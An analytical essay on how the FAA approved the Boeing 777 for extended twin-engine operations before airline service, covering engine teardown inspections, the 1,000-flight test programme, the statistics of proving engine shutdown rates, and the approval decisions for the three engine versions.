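How long a cracked part will last depends on how the crack grows as well as on its current size. Suppose engineers find a one-millimetre crack after 3,000 cycles in a part that will break when the crack reaches ten millimetres. If the crack has grown steadily from the first cycle, the part will break at 30,000 cycles. If it doubles in length every 500 cycles, the part will break before 4,700. The crack would be the same length at 3,000 cycles in both cases, so engineers would need to study how it grows, or keep running the part, to tell them apart.

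In these cases the test had run long enough to produce the damage, and engineers had found and recorded it. The failure was therefore more in how they interpreted the damage than in how long the test ran. More cycles might have turned some of the marks into obvious failures, but better analysis could have caught them without more running. In 1994 the FAA said that a complete teardown was planned for every 3,000-cycle engine and that its Reliability Assessment Board needed the results. But it missed the opportunity to require a teardown in the rules or specify what one should include, so each company decided for itself what counted as an adequate inspection.

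Inspecting the test engine could not reveal some important causes of engine problems. The FAA listed 24 early engine problems on the 777, and at least five came from mistakes in assembly or maintenance. In one case, someone upgrading a Pratt & Whitney engine had left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line, and the crew had to shut the engine down. Inspecting the test engine could not have revealed that cap, though it would have had a better chance of revealing a worn bearing or a housing that was beginning to crack.

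The FAA was also judging the reports with hindsight. An engine that has run 3,000 cycles will have many small marks, and most may be harmless. The FAA did not say how many other minor deviations the reports contained or how many of them never led to problems, so it is hard to tell how obvious the important ones should have been. It also reached this conclusion while agreeing to Boeing's request to relax the flight-test requirements, a decision that depended on the ground test being able to catch faults that develop with repeated flights. Neither point makes the finding wrong, because the matching conditions were in the original reports and the FAA had little reason to invent a weakness in a process it wanted to keep using.

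### The new inspection rule

The amended special conditions required a complete teardown of the engine and nacelle hardware after the 3,000 cycles. Engineers had to consider what could happen if any abnormal condition they found occurred in service, and then correct anything that might shut down an engine. The FAA added internal and external visual inspections for the engines used in the flight tests.

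In return, the FAA dropped the requirement to fly a high-cycle engine. A commenter had argued in 1994 that taking such an engine apart would be a better way to find developing problems than flying it. The FAA rejected the argument then, but by 2003 it considered a more thorough teardown more relevant than flying the engine.

In December 2003, GE announced that the GE90-115B, a more powerful engine for new versions of the 777, had completed a 3,000-cycle test (GE, 2003). The test included three diversions of 330 minutes each, and at times the engine vibrated at more than twice the limit for newly built engines. GE planned to run another engine for 13,000 cycles, with five workshop visits.

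*Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the FAA's final rule in the Federal Register, moved early-ETOPS engine testing into the agency's general rules. Under the 2010 guidance, an engine fails the inspection if a part's condition could cause a shutdown before mechanics would normally have checked that part in service. If the teardown reveals a kind of damage that the maintenance manual does not cover, the manufacturer has to add it to the manual. The guidance also warns that an apparently minor anomaly may become a major one after the engine runs longer or in a wider range of conditions. For unusual findings, it tells manufacturers to rely on "engineering judgment and experience", which the three companies had also relied on in the original teardowns.

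## The 1,000-flight programme and the flights with United Airlines

The ground tests measured how an engine stood up to repeated use, but not how it behaved in cold, thin air or in airline service, so the FAA also required test flights. For each type of engine, one complete 777 had to make at least 1,000 flights simulating airline operation, in the range of conditions it would normally meet. For at least 500 of those flights, it had to carry a high-cycle engine, which could be the one from the 3,000-cycle test or another that the FAA considered suitable.

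Boeing also had to operate and maintain the aircraft according to its published manuals. The FAA made this explicit after a commenter objected to "unique engineering allowances", the exceptions that a manufacturer's engineers can make for a test aircraft. For example, a Boeing engineer who knows that a small leak is harmless can approve the flight, whereas an airline mechanic at an overseas airport has only the manual. The FAA wanted to know whether the manuals' procedures were correct or would lead people into mistakes that caused shutdowns.

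An unplanned shutdown during the flights would not automatically have prevented Boeing from getting the approval. But if the repair needed a major redesign, the FAA would delay approval or allow a shorter diversion time, unless its Reliability Assessment Board accepted evidence that the repair worked.

### Why fly an old engine

At 39,000 feet, the air is normally about −56°C and at a fifth of sea-level pressure. An old engine has less margin to cope with these conditions than a new one. A worn seal, for example, might hold warm oil on a test stand but leak when stiffened by the cold. Engineers would miss that leak if they flew only new engines and ran old ones only on the ground.

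The FAA did not want the high-cycle engine to be worn out, so before installing it, engineers had to check that it met the maintenance manual's limits for staying in service, report any problems and repair them. The aircraft would then be in a condition in which an airline might reasonably have flown it.

### The Pratt & Whitney flights

Two Boeing managers described the plan in *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (The Seattle Times, 1993). Three aircraft, one for each engine type, would make 1,000 flights each, which they called the equivalent of a full year of airline service. Line crews from three airlines would fly 270 of the 3,000 flights.

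The Pratt & Whitney aircraft, known as WA004, was the fourth 777 built. It first flew on 28 October 1994, and Boeing had hoped to start the 1,000 flights soon afterwards. According to Flight International, the aircraft started them on 29 December, almost two months late, but then made up to 12 flights a day. Norris reported that United's part of the programme ended on 3 May 1995. If the 1,000 flights also ended then, Boeing averaged about eight a day.

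The FAA let the flights begin with the ground tests half complete, but the risk was limited. Boeing planned to install the high-cycle engine after the first 500 flights. Even at 12 flights a day, that was six weeks away, in early February, and Pratt & Whitney had finished the ground test by then. The flights carried no passengers, and Aviation Week reported that timely approval of the basic design did not depend on a trouble-free programme.

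The main risk was to Boeing's schedule. If the ground-test engine had broken in its last 1,500 cycles, Boeing would have had to change the design and then persuade the FAA that flights made with the old parts still counted. The evidence was also somewhat weaker, because engineers could not use the full ground results to decide what to watch for during the first few hundred flights.

In February 1995, two cabin decompressions happened within hours of each other, in Hawaii and Seattle. The FAA temporarily limited the 777 to 25,000 feet, which prevented testing at its normal cruising altitude. Flight International attributed both decompressions to a failed clamp, which Boeing redesigned.

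United's flight and ground staff joined Boeing for 90 of the flights, totalling 400 hours. Associated Press' *Boeing 777 Clears Key Hurdle* places those hours at the end of the programme. One trip was to London Heathrow, where fire engines greeted the aircraft with an arch of water, according to Aviation Week's *UNITED CONDUCTS*. During the 777's flight testing, crews also flew eight diversions of 180 minutes each on one engine, Flight International reported.

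Boeing tested the engine at two take-off thrust settings, 77,000 and 84,000 pounds. It spent the last few days collecting "hot-and-high" data, from conditions in which thin air reduces both thrust and lift. Boeing tested the General Electric version in the cold, basing the aircraft on Baffin Island in northern Canada, according to Flight International.

The 1,000-flight programme totalled 1,400 hours, according to Glende. United flew its first 777s at a rate of about 3,800 hours a year each. Boeing's description of the programme as a "full year of airline service" was fair, even modest, as a count of take-offs by a long-haul aircraft, but in hours the programme equalled less than five months of service at United's rate.

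### What airline staff could find

Test pilots are imperfect substitutes for airline crews because they know the aircraft too well. They may have helped to write the procedures, they usually know which failure a test will bring on, and they can ask the engineers who designed the part. A line pilot who sees an unfamiliar warning follows the checklist as he understands it. He is much more likely than a test pilot to get an ambiguous step wrong, and Boeing can then rewrite that step.

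The same applies to mechanics, who may assemble an oil pipe badly when working from printed instructions. The FAA wanted a large number of flights partly because, it noted, such mistakes tend to cause trouble early in a flight. Each of United's 90 flights also tested whether its staff could prepare the aircraft correctly.

Boeing still brings in airline pilots for this purpose. Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026) describes an evaluation of the newest 777's flight deck involving more than 200 of them. Boeing developed about 70 flight scenarios, and observers wrote over 10,000 notes in the fourth phase alone.

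But the 1995 flights simulated only part of an airline's work. Gordon McKinzie, who managed the 777 programme at United, told Norris and Kingsley-Jones that nobody had worked in the cabin on the ETOPS flights and that the aircraft had carried no commercial cargo. Nobody had opened the rearmost passenger doors either. In the first winter of service, water collected around a cable seal and froze a door mechanism, which staff thawed with flight attendants' hair dryers. Springs also broke in the guides that steer cargo containers into place. Boeing could have found both faults earlier with a fuller simulation.

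That explanation does not cover the springs that help to retract the main landing gear. They had been cracking "from day one", McKinzie said, and the test aircraft must have raised its landing gear about a thousand times. There were two springs for redundancy, so a cracked one would hardly matter to a test crew. United, however, had to replace it before the next flight, because it was not on the list of faults with which the aircraft could still depart.

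In February 1996 United wrote to Boeing that the 777's reliability was "a major disappointment". Mechanical problems had occurred at about twice the rate United expected over the previous two months, according to The Seattle Times' *United Unhappy With 777* (1996). Yet the aircraft built by the end of 1995 were only half a percentage point short of Boeing's target, with 97.5 per cent of departures free of mechanical disruption against a goal of 98. Ron Ostrowski, who ran the 777 programme, said that Boeing had raised expectations itself by promoting the advance testing so heavily. Both companies still considered the introduction smoother than those of the 747 and 767.

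Most of these faults delayed aircraft on the ground, so they count more against Boeing's promise of a mature aircraft than against the ETOPS approval. But a few had led United's crews to make five unscheduled landings since June 1995, including one for an unusual loss of oil and another for a landing-gear door that would not close.

### How many of the flights were long

In 2003, when Boeing wanted to certify two new long-range versions of the 777, the FAA reviewed what the original flights had achieved. It wrote in the Federal Register that during the three 1,000-cycle tests "only 91 of the total 1000 cycles" had lasted two hours or more. The total is unclear, because three such tests make 3,000 cycles. The FAA's draft that June doesn't clarify it, because it used the same phrase.

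The published hours help. If Glende's total refers to the Pratt & Whitney aircraft, its flights divide like this:

| Flights | Number | Hours | Average length (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With United | 90 | 400 | 4.4 |
| All others | 910 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1.4 |

The Rolls-Royce aircraft had a similar programme and flew 91 route sectors with Cathay Pacific, according to Flight International. If only 91 flights in all three programmes had lasted two hours, most of the flights with United and Cathay Pacific would have been short, which is hard to reconcile with United's average. The FAA almost certainly meant 91 in each 1,000, or gave the figure for one programme. In either case, the long flights were probably the same flights as those with the airlines.

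The eight diversions fit this reading only if they overlapped with the airline flights or took place outside the 1,000. A flight that includes three hours on one engine lasts more than three hours, so eight more would have brought the number of long flights to nearly 100. Flight International reports only that the diversions happened during flight testing. Although the approval was for crossing oceans, then, the aircraft spent very little of the programme in long cruise apart from its flights with United.

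### From reliability to capability

Boeing and the FAA had chosen short flights because engines fail most often when they are working hardest. Industry data that the FAA cited in 2003 put the shutdown rate during take-off at 6 to 16 times the average for all flying, and the rate during climb at 2.5 to 4.5 times. Short flights allowed Boeing to make 1,000 take-offs in 1,400 hours, compared with 200 if each flight had lasted seven hours.

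A commenter had noticed the drawback in 1994 and asked that at least 5 per cent of the flights match real ETOPS flights in altitude and length, so that the aircraft would spend hours in the cold. The FAA agreed that such flights were necessary but refused to set a percentage, saying that this would limit its ability to develop a suitable test plan. The airline flights probably brought the share to at least 5 per cent anyway.

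By 2003 the FAA gave much more weight to cruise. Few engine shutdowns happen during cruise, but those are the ones that matter for ETOPS, because an engine that stops just after take-off leaves the crew close to an airport. The FAA and the industry had traditionally treated cruise and take-off shutdowns alike, reasoning that correcting every cause of shutdowns would make the whole engine sound. This approach works for known causes, but others, such as the freezing of trapped water, may not appear until the engine has spent hours at altitude.

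Slow leaks are another example. In October 1996, about five hours into a flight, the crew of a 777 with Rolls-Royce engines noticed that one engine was losing oil and diverted. Mechanics found a crack in the housing around a drive shaft. On a flight of 66 minutes, the average for the Pratt & Whitney aircraft excluding United's, the crew might have landed before the loss was obvious. But the crack may have needed many take-offs to form, so long flights alone might not have exposed it.

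The FAA also reconsidered what it meant to complete the flights without a major engine failure. None of the three aircraft had one during its 1,000 flights, although engine problems found in other tests had affected when and how the flights went ahead. The FAA now explained that it had expected no significant failures. Even one in so little flying by a single aircraft would have suggested that the design was unsuitable. The absence of failures was therefore much weaker evidence for the engine than a failure would have been against it.

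The 737-700 fleet flew for about 30,000 engine-hours before the first of the shutdowns that delayed its ETOPS approval in 1998. The 777 programme's 1,400 hours amount to 2,800 engine-hours. The FAA concluded that it could not have expected a 1,000-flight test to reveal the 737's faults when 30,000 engine-hours of airline service had revealed none of them.

So the agency changed the purpose of the flights from demonstrating reliability to demonstrating capability. Reliability depends on how often something fails, and measuring it takes a great deal of flying. Capability is whether the aircraft can do a particular thing, such as fly for three hours on one engine with part of its electrical power gone and land safely at an unfamiliar airport. One successful attempt is good evidence of capability, and a failed attempt may show exactly what needs fixing.

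The amended conditions set no minimum number of flights. Boeing had to fly diversions of the maximum length on one engine, divided evenly among the test engines, and fly other diversions with the worst reasonably probable system failures. It had to make flights as long as any that airlines would make, climbing in steps as the aircraft burned fuel, and use a variety of airports, including some that airlines would rely on for diversions. It also had to leave the aircraft repeatedly in humid or bad weather and then take it on a long, cold cruise. Crews had to show that they could handle an emergency with whatever instruments still worked. Simpson and Ausrotas had wanted something close to this in 1987, but with airlines doing the practising.

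Boeing could now spread the work over several aircraft. The FAA accepted that this would reveal more of the variation between aircraft, and that no programme of this size could reveal much about parts wearing out at the end of their lives. The testing would also finish sooner. For the 777-300ER, the first version tested under the new terms, two aircraft made 38 flights in 267 hours, according to Boeing (2003). That is about seven hours a flight, five times the average in 1995. Boeing's plans for the 777-9 follow the same approach. The ETOPS tests will include trans-oceanic routes and extended diversions, according to Boeing's *Seventh 777-9 completes first flight* (2026).

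With 38 take-offs instead of 1,000, the FAA relied almost entirely on the ground test and its new teardown to find faults that develop with repeated use. There were also far fewer chances for a mechanic's mistake to reveal a problem. The FAA answered that Boeing had to check maintenance procedures in a separate programme, and that mechanics could demonstrate the normal tasks in fewer than 1,000 flights. Fewer flights are probably enough to show that a task can be done correctly, but the argument is less convincing for errors that a competent mechanic makes once in several hundred attempts.

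## What the tests could prove about engine failure rates

An engine that just meets the 180-minute standard shuts down about once in 50,000 hours, and no 777 test engine ran anywhere near that long. A commenter on the FAA's draft conditions objected that a test programme could not demonstrate reliability as high as ETOPS requires with enough statistical confidence. The commenter also saw no clear relationship between the number of problems in certification tests and later rates of engine shutdown or generator failure, and proposed keeping the numerical shutdown limits from AC 120-42A and requiring Boeing to show by "a rational method" that it met them.

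The FAA accepted that no practical test could establish a shutdown rate with much confidence, but it rejected the proposed remedy. It replied that such a method did not seem achievable, so it set no rate. It added that rates calculated from a few engines can mislead. Missing a target rate would only delay the programme, whereas reviewing each problem would let Boeing correct the cause.

The rule said that failures in the flight tests had to match, in type and frequency, those on twins with 180-minute approval. Another commenter worried that someone might take this to mean that 1,000 flights were enough to measure reliability, and proposed adding a sentence to deny it. The FAA agreed that the flights would not measure reliability, but thought the sentence unnecessary. It expected only that, "in gross terms", the test aircraft would have the same kinds of problems about as often as twins in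 service.

That rule is more reasonable than it looks, because problems are much more common than shutdowns. Boeing reported nine problems from the flights with high-cycle engines. If all three programmes were as long as Pratt & Whitney's, they totalled about 8,400 engine-hours. Engines with the shutdown rate set by the 180-minute standard would average 0.17 shutdowns in that time. A regulator can compare nine problems with the number on other aircraft, but can learn very little from counting shutdowns when the expected number is so far below one.

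### How much a clean test shows

Suppose an engine has the same small chance, λ, of shutting down in every hour it runs. Its chance of running for *T* hours without a shutdown is then

*P* = e^(−λ*T*)

Suppose a test runs for *T* engine-hours without a shutdown. It shows with 95 per cent confidence that the shutdown rate is below λ if engines with rate λ would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it, which happens when λ*T* is about 3. Showing that the rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours therefore takes about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown.

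The 1,000 flights with Pratt & Whitney engines provided about 2,800 engine-hours. On a generous assumption, other test flying brought the total to 3,000 flight hours, or 6,000 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns in that time, Boeing could claim at 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is 25 times the standard.

The table compares such a test with the 250,000 engine-hours that the FAA normally wanted.

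| True rate (shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours) | Chance of none in 6,000 hours | Average number in 250,000 hours | Chance of five or fewer in 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (the standard) | 89% | 5 | 62% |
| 0.04 | 79% | 10 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 25 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 0.50 | 5% | 125 | effectively none |

An engine five times worse than the standard would probably pass the test. In the normal service period, it would almost certainly reveal itself.

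These figures support the FAA's decision not to set a limit on the shutdown rate in the tests. If the FAA had set the limit at 0.02, a single shutdown in 6,000 hours would have produced a measured rate of 0.17, and the engine would not have passed. That rule would have rejected 11 per cent of engines that met the standard and accepted 55 per cent of engines five times worse.

But dropping the requirement did not supply the missing evidence. If a regulator initially thought the engine equally likely to meet the standard or to be five times worse, 6,000 hours without a shutdown should raise the estimated chance that it meets the standard from 50 to 62 per cent. At least one shutdown in those hours would have moved the estimate much further, to an 80 per cent chance that the engine was five times worse.

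The service record that the tests replaced wasn't proof of the failure rate either. Five shutdowns in 250,000 engine hours average 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but they show with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.042. To show a rate of 0.02 or lower with the same confidence, a fleet could have had no more than one shutdown in those hours. The FAA had always made up for this uncertainty by investigating individual failures. Early ETOPS approval therefore wasn't guesswork, but it did rely on a statistical record roughly forty times shorter.

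### Counting flights instead of hours

The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that all engines are alike, that failures are unrelated and that test conditions match those in service. None of these assumptions is quite true. Parts wear, and some engines leave the factory with faults that others lack. The 737-700 fleet, for instance, flew about 30,000 engine-hours without a shutdown before it had a run of them in 1998. Even if the rate had been constant, that record would support an upper limit no lower than 0.1 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

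Assuming that shutdown risk depends on hours weakens Boeing's case more than any other assumption, because much of the risk comes from take-off and climb. The ground-test engine completed 3,000 simulated flights and the two engines on the test aircraft made 1,000 real flights each, for a total of 5,000 cycles. If shutdowns depended entirely on cycles, and airline flights averaged eight hours, those cycles would be equivalent to 40,000 engine-hours of service. With no shutdowns, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.075 per 1,000 engine-hours, less than four times the standard. An engine five times worse than the standard would have only a 2 per cent chance of completing the tests without a shutdown.

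This result is much better for Boeing, but it is the most favourable case. It gives no weight to time in cruise and treats a handful of test engines as if they represented every engine the factory would build. The true value of the tests was probably between the two estimates, and neither reaches 0.02.

### The A320's two shutdowns

A short record can also make a good engine look bad. The A320's early rate of 0.14 came from a single shutdown, which is statistically compatible with any true rate from about 0.004 to 0.8, or from a fifth of the 180-minute limit to forty times the limit. The measured rate of zero the day before the shutdown was no more informative.

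That one shutdown then stayed in the average for a year. By the time it dropped out, the fleet had grown and the rate was below 0.02. With one shutdown, the rate is that low only if the fleet flies more than 50,000 engine-hours in twelve months, so the measured rate could hardly have met the standard much sooner, however good the engines were.

The A320's two engine shutdowns in two years fit the FAA's view that it was reliable from the start. But they would demonstrate a rate of no more than 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, at 95 per cent confidence, only if the fleet had flown at least about 315,000 engine-hours, and the FAA did not give the fleet's total. Its conclusion is convincing because the rate stayed below the limit over the years of airline service that followed.

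### The FAA's argument from causes

Instead of statistics, the FAA relied on its view that when components disappoint, the cause is usually a basic flaw and seldom a random failure. It added that extensive enough testing could have found most of those flaws. If so, the number of test hours matters less than whether the tests provoke every likely kind of failure.

Two engines could each have 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours in service for different reasons. The first might have one badly designed part that breaks in every engine after about 2,500 eight-hour flights. The second might have fifty minor weaknesses, each of which stops an engine once in a million hours. A 3,000-cycle test would almost certainly expose the first engine's bad part, but the second engine would have about a 74 per cent chance of running for 6,000 hours without a shutdown. The FAA was betting that a new engine's problems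 would mostly be of the first kind.

The FAA's 2003 review of the test engines partly supports relying on testing instead of a track record, since most of the 777's early engine faults were the kind that tests can catch.

The FAA also answered the commenter who saw no clear relationship between design problems in certification and those in service. It argued that programmes with few problems in certification had generally gone on to have few in service. This seems plausible, since a careful design team should have fewer problems at both stages, but the FAA gave no figures. Even a strong correlation would only have helped it rank the 777 against other aircraft, not predict whether the shutdown rate would be 0.02 or 0.06.

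Problem counts are also hard to interpret because a more thorough test finds more problems, even in an equally good design. Boeing was testing the 777 more thoroughly than any earlier airliner, so a high count might have meant only that the tests were working. A low count might have meant that engineers were missing problems. The FAA left its Reliability Assessment Board to use its judgement in interpreting the count.

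### Research on very high reliability

In 1993, while the FAA was consulting on the 777, two papers examined how far testing can show that a critical system is safe. Both are mainly about software and neither discusses ETOPS, but much of their reasoning applies to any complex design.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in ten million hours. They calculate the expected length of a test as

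*D* = μ*r*/*n*

where μ is the average time to failure, *r* is the number of failures the testers wait for and *n* is the number of copies on test. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, μ is about ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Jet engines are far from that category. At the 180-minute standard μ is 50,000 hours, so thirty engines running continuously would have their first shutdown after about ten weeks on average. They would complete the 150,000 hours needed for a clean demonstration in seven months. Nobody proposed this for the 777, and the cost in engines and fuel would have been enormous, but it was possible in principle. Running the engines on the ground would still not have exposed them to the cold air at 39,000 feet.

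If engines fail at the standard rate and a diversion takes three hours, a twin-engine aircraft would lose both engines about once in 400 million flight hours. That puts the event in the ultrareliable category, too rare to measure by testing, so regulators multiply the two engines' failure rates instead. This calculation is valid only if the engines fail independently.

Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable, though unprovable, to assume that physical faults in well-separated hardware are independent, but unreasonable to assume the same of design flaws. The FAA defended the tests by saying that most early trouble came from flaws in design and manufacture. A twin's two engines have the same design, so to the extent that the FAA was right, it could rely less on multiplying their failure rates to estimate the chance of losing both.

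Two engines with the same weak part will usually fail on different days. A flaw will stop both within three hours only if they share a trigger, such as weather, contaminated fuel or a fault in control software that both engines use. Suppose such causes stopped both engines once in 100 million flight hours. That would be four times as often as the formula predicts for unrelated failures, yet 250,000 engine-hours of service would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of including a case. The traditional service record was therefore almost as uninformative about shared causes as the tests were. The FAA had to rely mainly on the design reviews and on rules for airline maintenance to protect against them.

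### Where the confidence came from

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that someone who starts with no relevant knowledge, and sees a system run for a certain time without failing, should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. By that rule, 6,000 engine-hours without a shutdown would leave a 50 per cent chance of one in the next 6,000, compared with 11 per cent for an engine that met the standard.

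The FAA already knew a great deal about large jet engines, and Pratt & Whitney's engine was developed from one already in service. But the more the FAA relied on that knowledge, the less the test could change its estimate of the shutdown rate. Suppose it had trusted the record of related engines enough to treat the new one as if it had already flown 250,000 hours with five shutdowns. After 6,000 more hours without a shutdown, its estimate would have fallen only from 0.020 to 0.0195 shutdowns per 1,000 hours. The test's main value was that it might have exposed a fault showing that the new engine did not resemble the related ones after all.

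So the statistical case depends heavily on how similar the new engine was to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a new product may differ from its predecessors in an important way that nobody has noticed. They are equally wary of trusting a product because its development method has worked before. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, they put the chance that it will succeed again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Boeing's method for early ETOPS had not yet been used for a complete programme, so the formula gives it an even chance of success.

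Fixing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but progress slows because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only further running without failures can rule that out.

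Engine reliability is easier to test than software reliability in some ways. Engineers can deliberately overload a mechanical part and reasonably expect it to last longer under normal loads, which is why the vibration in the 3,000-cycle test was so useful. Software has no general equivalent, because a program that has handled much heavier use can still fail on an unusual combination of inputs. The 777's engines had digital controls, however, so part of each engine had the same weakness.

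### Long service and stable designs

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024), who studies technological risk, trusts tests even less. He argues that tests and models are inherently limited, so even a rigorous assessment can leave errors that nobody could have detected. In theory, engineers should not be able to build something as reliable as a modern airliner and know that they have succeeded. He attributes aviation's success to long service with designs that change slowly. Airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft, manufacturers learn from the failures, and the next model keeps most of what worked.

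Downer (2016), in *The Aviation Paradox*, thinks we cannot know the reliability of nuclear reactors in the way we can know that of airliners. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that some failures are impossible to foresee and that highly innovative systems are more likely to suffer them.

Approving the 777 before it had any service departed only partly from the practice that, on this view, made airliners safe. The aircraft had no record of its own, but Boeing could draw on a good deal of experience with others. It had searched the records of its earlier aircraft for faults, and it kept the arrangement of two large turbofans under the wings that airlines had used for years. Pratt & Whitney's engine was also closely related to engines already in service. Downer's argument is harder to reconcile with the FAA's refusal to distinguish between derivative and new engines. If reliability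 comes from stable designs, then General Electric's GE90, which drew less on earlier designs, should have had to prove more, as the European regulators insisted.

### What a mistake would have cost

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit on what anyone can validate in advance depends on the system and the available evidence, so no single number applies to every case. Where the evidence falls short, they suggest, regulators could openly accept a less demanding requirement for the first part of a system's life. Regulators would then be deciding how much risk is acceptable, without claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

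We can roughly estimate that risk for the 777. Suppose the engine had been five times worse than the standard and had passed its tests anyway. Ten aircraft, each flying 3,800 hours a year, would have logged 76,000 engine-hours in their first year, with seven or eight shutdowns. If every hour of flying had been three hours from an airport, the chance that any of those flights would lose both engines from unrelated causes would have been about 1 in 440, compared with 1 in 11,000 for engines at the standard. The real chance would have been lower, because airliners spend only part of their time that far from an airport. The first shutdown would probably have come within about five weeks, and Boeing would have had to report it to the FAA.

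## The approval decisions and the objections to them

The FAA had set no shutdown rate for the 777 to meet, so the Reliability Assessment Board, a panel of FAA staff, had to judge whether the test results were good enough. The board made a recommendation, and the manager of the Transport Airplane Directorate, the FAA office that certifies airliners, made the decision.

### How the board judged a failure

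The FAA already had a board that assessed engines for ETOPS. A new board had to assess the whole aircraft, and a commenter worried that engine specialists would still dominate it. The FAA would not reserve seats for other specialists, but it asked for members from offices dealing with certification, maintenance and airline operations. For the Pratt & Whitney version, it also asked the office that supervised United. Some of the people who would later oversee the aircraft in service therefore had a say in whether it was ready.

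Boeing had to use an FAA-approved tracking system to report every problem that could affect ETOPS safety. For each one, the board considered how the failure had happened, what it could do to an aircraft far from an airport, and whether Boeing's fix would work. A fix could be a new part, a change in manufacturing, or a new procedure for pilots or mechanics. Boeing had to support each fix with tests or analysis, and also deal with any similar weakness elsewhere in the design. After the clamp failures that depressurised two cabins, for example, a stronger clamp would not have been enough if Boeing had used the same weak design in other places.

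The FAA called this approach "fix all problems" and had used it for earlier ETOPS approvals, but the board now applied it to a few test aircraft instead of an airline fleet.

When the board compared the 777's failures with those of approved twins, it counted only failures of parts that matched the design Boeing wanted certified. This was reasonable, since no airline would fly with a part that Boeing had discarded. But it meant that a redesign could remove a failure from the comparison and put a less-tested part on the aircraft. The rule required the board to use "engineering judgment" to decide how much testing the new part needed.

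The board could also accept an interim measure, such as an extra inspection, until a better part arrived several months after the aircraft entered service. It had to check that the interim measures were acceptable in combination, because a crew or mechanic who can manage one extra task may struggle with six. Such an arrangement may explain why airlines received engines with turbine vanes that Pratt & Whitney already planned to replace.

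If fixing a serious fault required a major redesign that the board did not trust, the FAA would delay the approval or shorten the permitted diversion time. The shorter time gave the board an option between full approval and none. Without it, the board would have been under strong pressure to approve an aircraft that was nearly ready and already sold.

In the end it did not need the option. The FAA reported in 2003 that the board had reviewed each engine design problem from the certification tests and found all three versions suitable, provided Boeing made the corrections listed in an appendix to each of the board's final reports.

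### What Boeing still owed after approval

The reporting system stayed in force for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service. Besides engine shutdowns, Boeing had to report any failure that could prevent a safe flight and landing or make it harder for a crew to cope with an emergency. The FAA could therefore learn of an oil leak that a mechanic noticed at the gate before it stopped an engine over the ocean.

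Boeing seems to have filed many reports. In the FAA's list of early engine problems, the first entry for the Pratt & Whitney version is report number 101, from October 1995, and the last is number 385, from March 1997. If Boeing numbered its reports consecutively, it filed about 285 in under eighteen months. Seven of these appear on the FAA's list, and the rest were presumably less serious or concerned other systems.

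One commenter wanted Boeing to bring every reported problem under control within 30 days. The FAA refused to set a deadline, because a dangerous fault might need attention sooner and a minor one could wait. The board would decide case by case. For serious faults, the FAA could issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines to inspect or modify their aircraft. It could also stop ETOPS flights until the airlines complied, or withdraw the approval.

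The test engines that the manufacturers kept running ahead of the fleet could reveal wear before it caused trouble in service, but not a mechanic's mistake or a manufacturing defect in another engine. The FAA depended on the reports to learn of those faults, and a report usually comes after the fault has appeared on an aircraft carrying passengers.

The system also depends on engineers fixing faults faster than the fleet produces new ones. United had received only ten 777s by early 1996, and this slow start was an unplanned safeguard because it gave Boeing time to investigate. The 737-700 fleet grew much faster, and in 1998 new problems appeared before engineers had fixed the old ones. The FAA concluded that above a certain rate of fleet growth, this kind of supervision could require so many people that a manufacturer might do better to wait for the normal service record.

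### One version out of three

The FAA issued the type certificate for the Pratt & Whitney version in April 1995. Boeing had wanted ETOPS approval at the same time, but the test flights with United continued into May. According to Boeing (1998), the longer 777-300 became the first airliner to receive both on the same day, in May 1998.

On 24 May the FAA wrote that Boeing had met the requirements of the plan for operational approval. The 180-minute type design approval followed on 30 May. In 1990 Broderick would not have signed a contract that depended on such an approval, but at the ceremony, DeSantis reports, he called the 777 "the finest, most reliable and safest airplane ever delivered". The 777 had not yet carried a passenger, so "most reliable" was a prediction. United made the first commercial flight, from London to Washington, on 7 June.

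DeSantis, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that FAA officials spent 120,000 hours on the 777, about three times as many as on any other aircraft. That is roughly a year's work for sixty people. He adds that early ETOPS lengthened the certification by nine months.

The other two versions took much longer than Boeing expected. The forecasts in this table are the ones a company spokesman gave the Associated Press in May 1995.

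| Engine | Forecast for 180-minute approval | Actual approval | Approved at entry into service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | – | 30 May 1995 | Yes |
| General Electric GE90 | August 1995 | October 1996 | No |
| Rolls-Royce Trent 800 | January 1996 | October 1996 | No |

Only one of the three versions had 180-minute approval when it entered service. Approval for the General Electric version came fourteen months later than that forecast and ten months later than the December target that FlightGlobal had reported. Boeing's 1989 policy had promised this capability on every new twin from the first day.

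The delays are mildly reassuring about the FAA, because airlines were waiting for these aircraft and the agency let them enter service without ETOPS approval instead of waiving the remaining tests. Some airlines could accept this. In May 1995 Norris reported that British Airways, which had chosen General Electric engines, no longer planned to use its 777s on ETOPS routes at first.

The delays also reduce the number of examples of early ETOPS from three to one, since the board assessed only the Pratt & Whitney version without any evidence from airline service. By October 1996 the General Electric and Rolls-Royce versions had carried passengers for months, so the board had some evidence of this kind when it finished assessing them. The FAA later reported that none of the three engine types had a shutdown in its first year of service.

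### Pilots, passengers and Airbus

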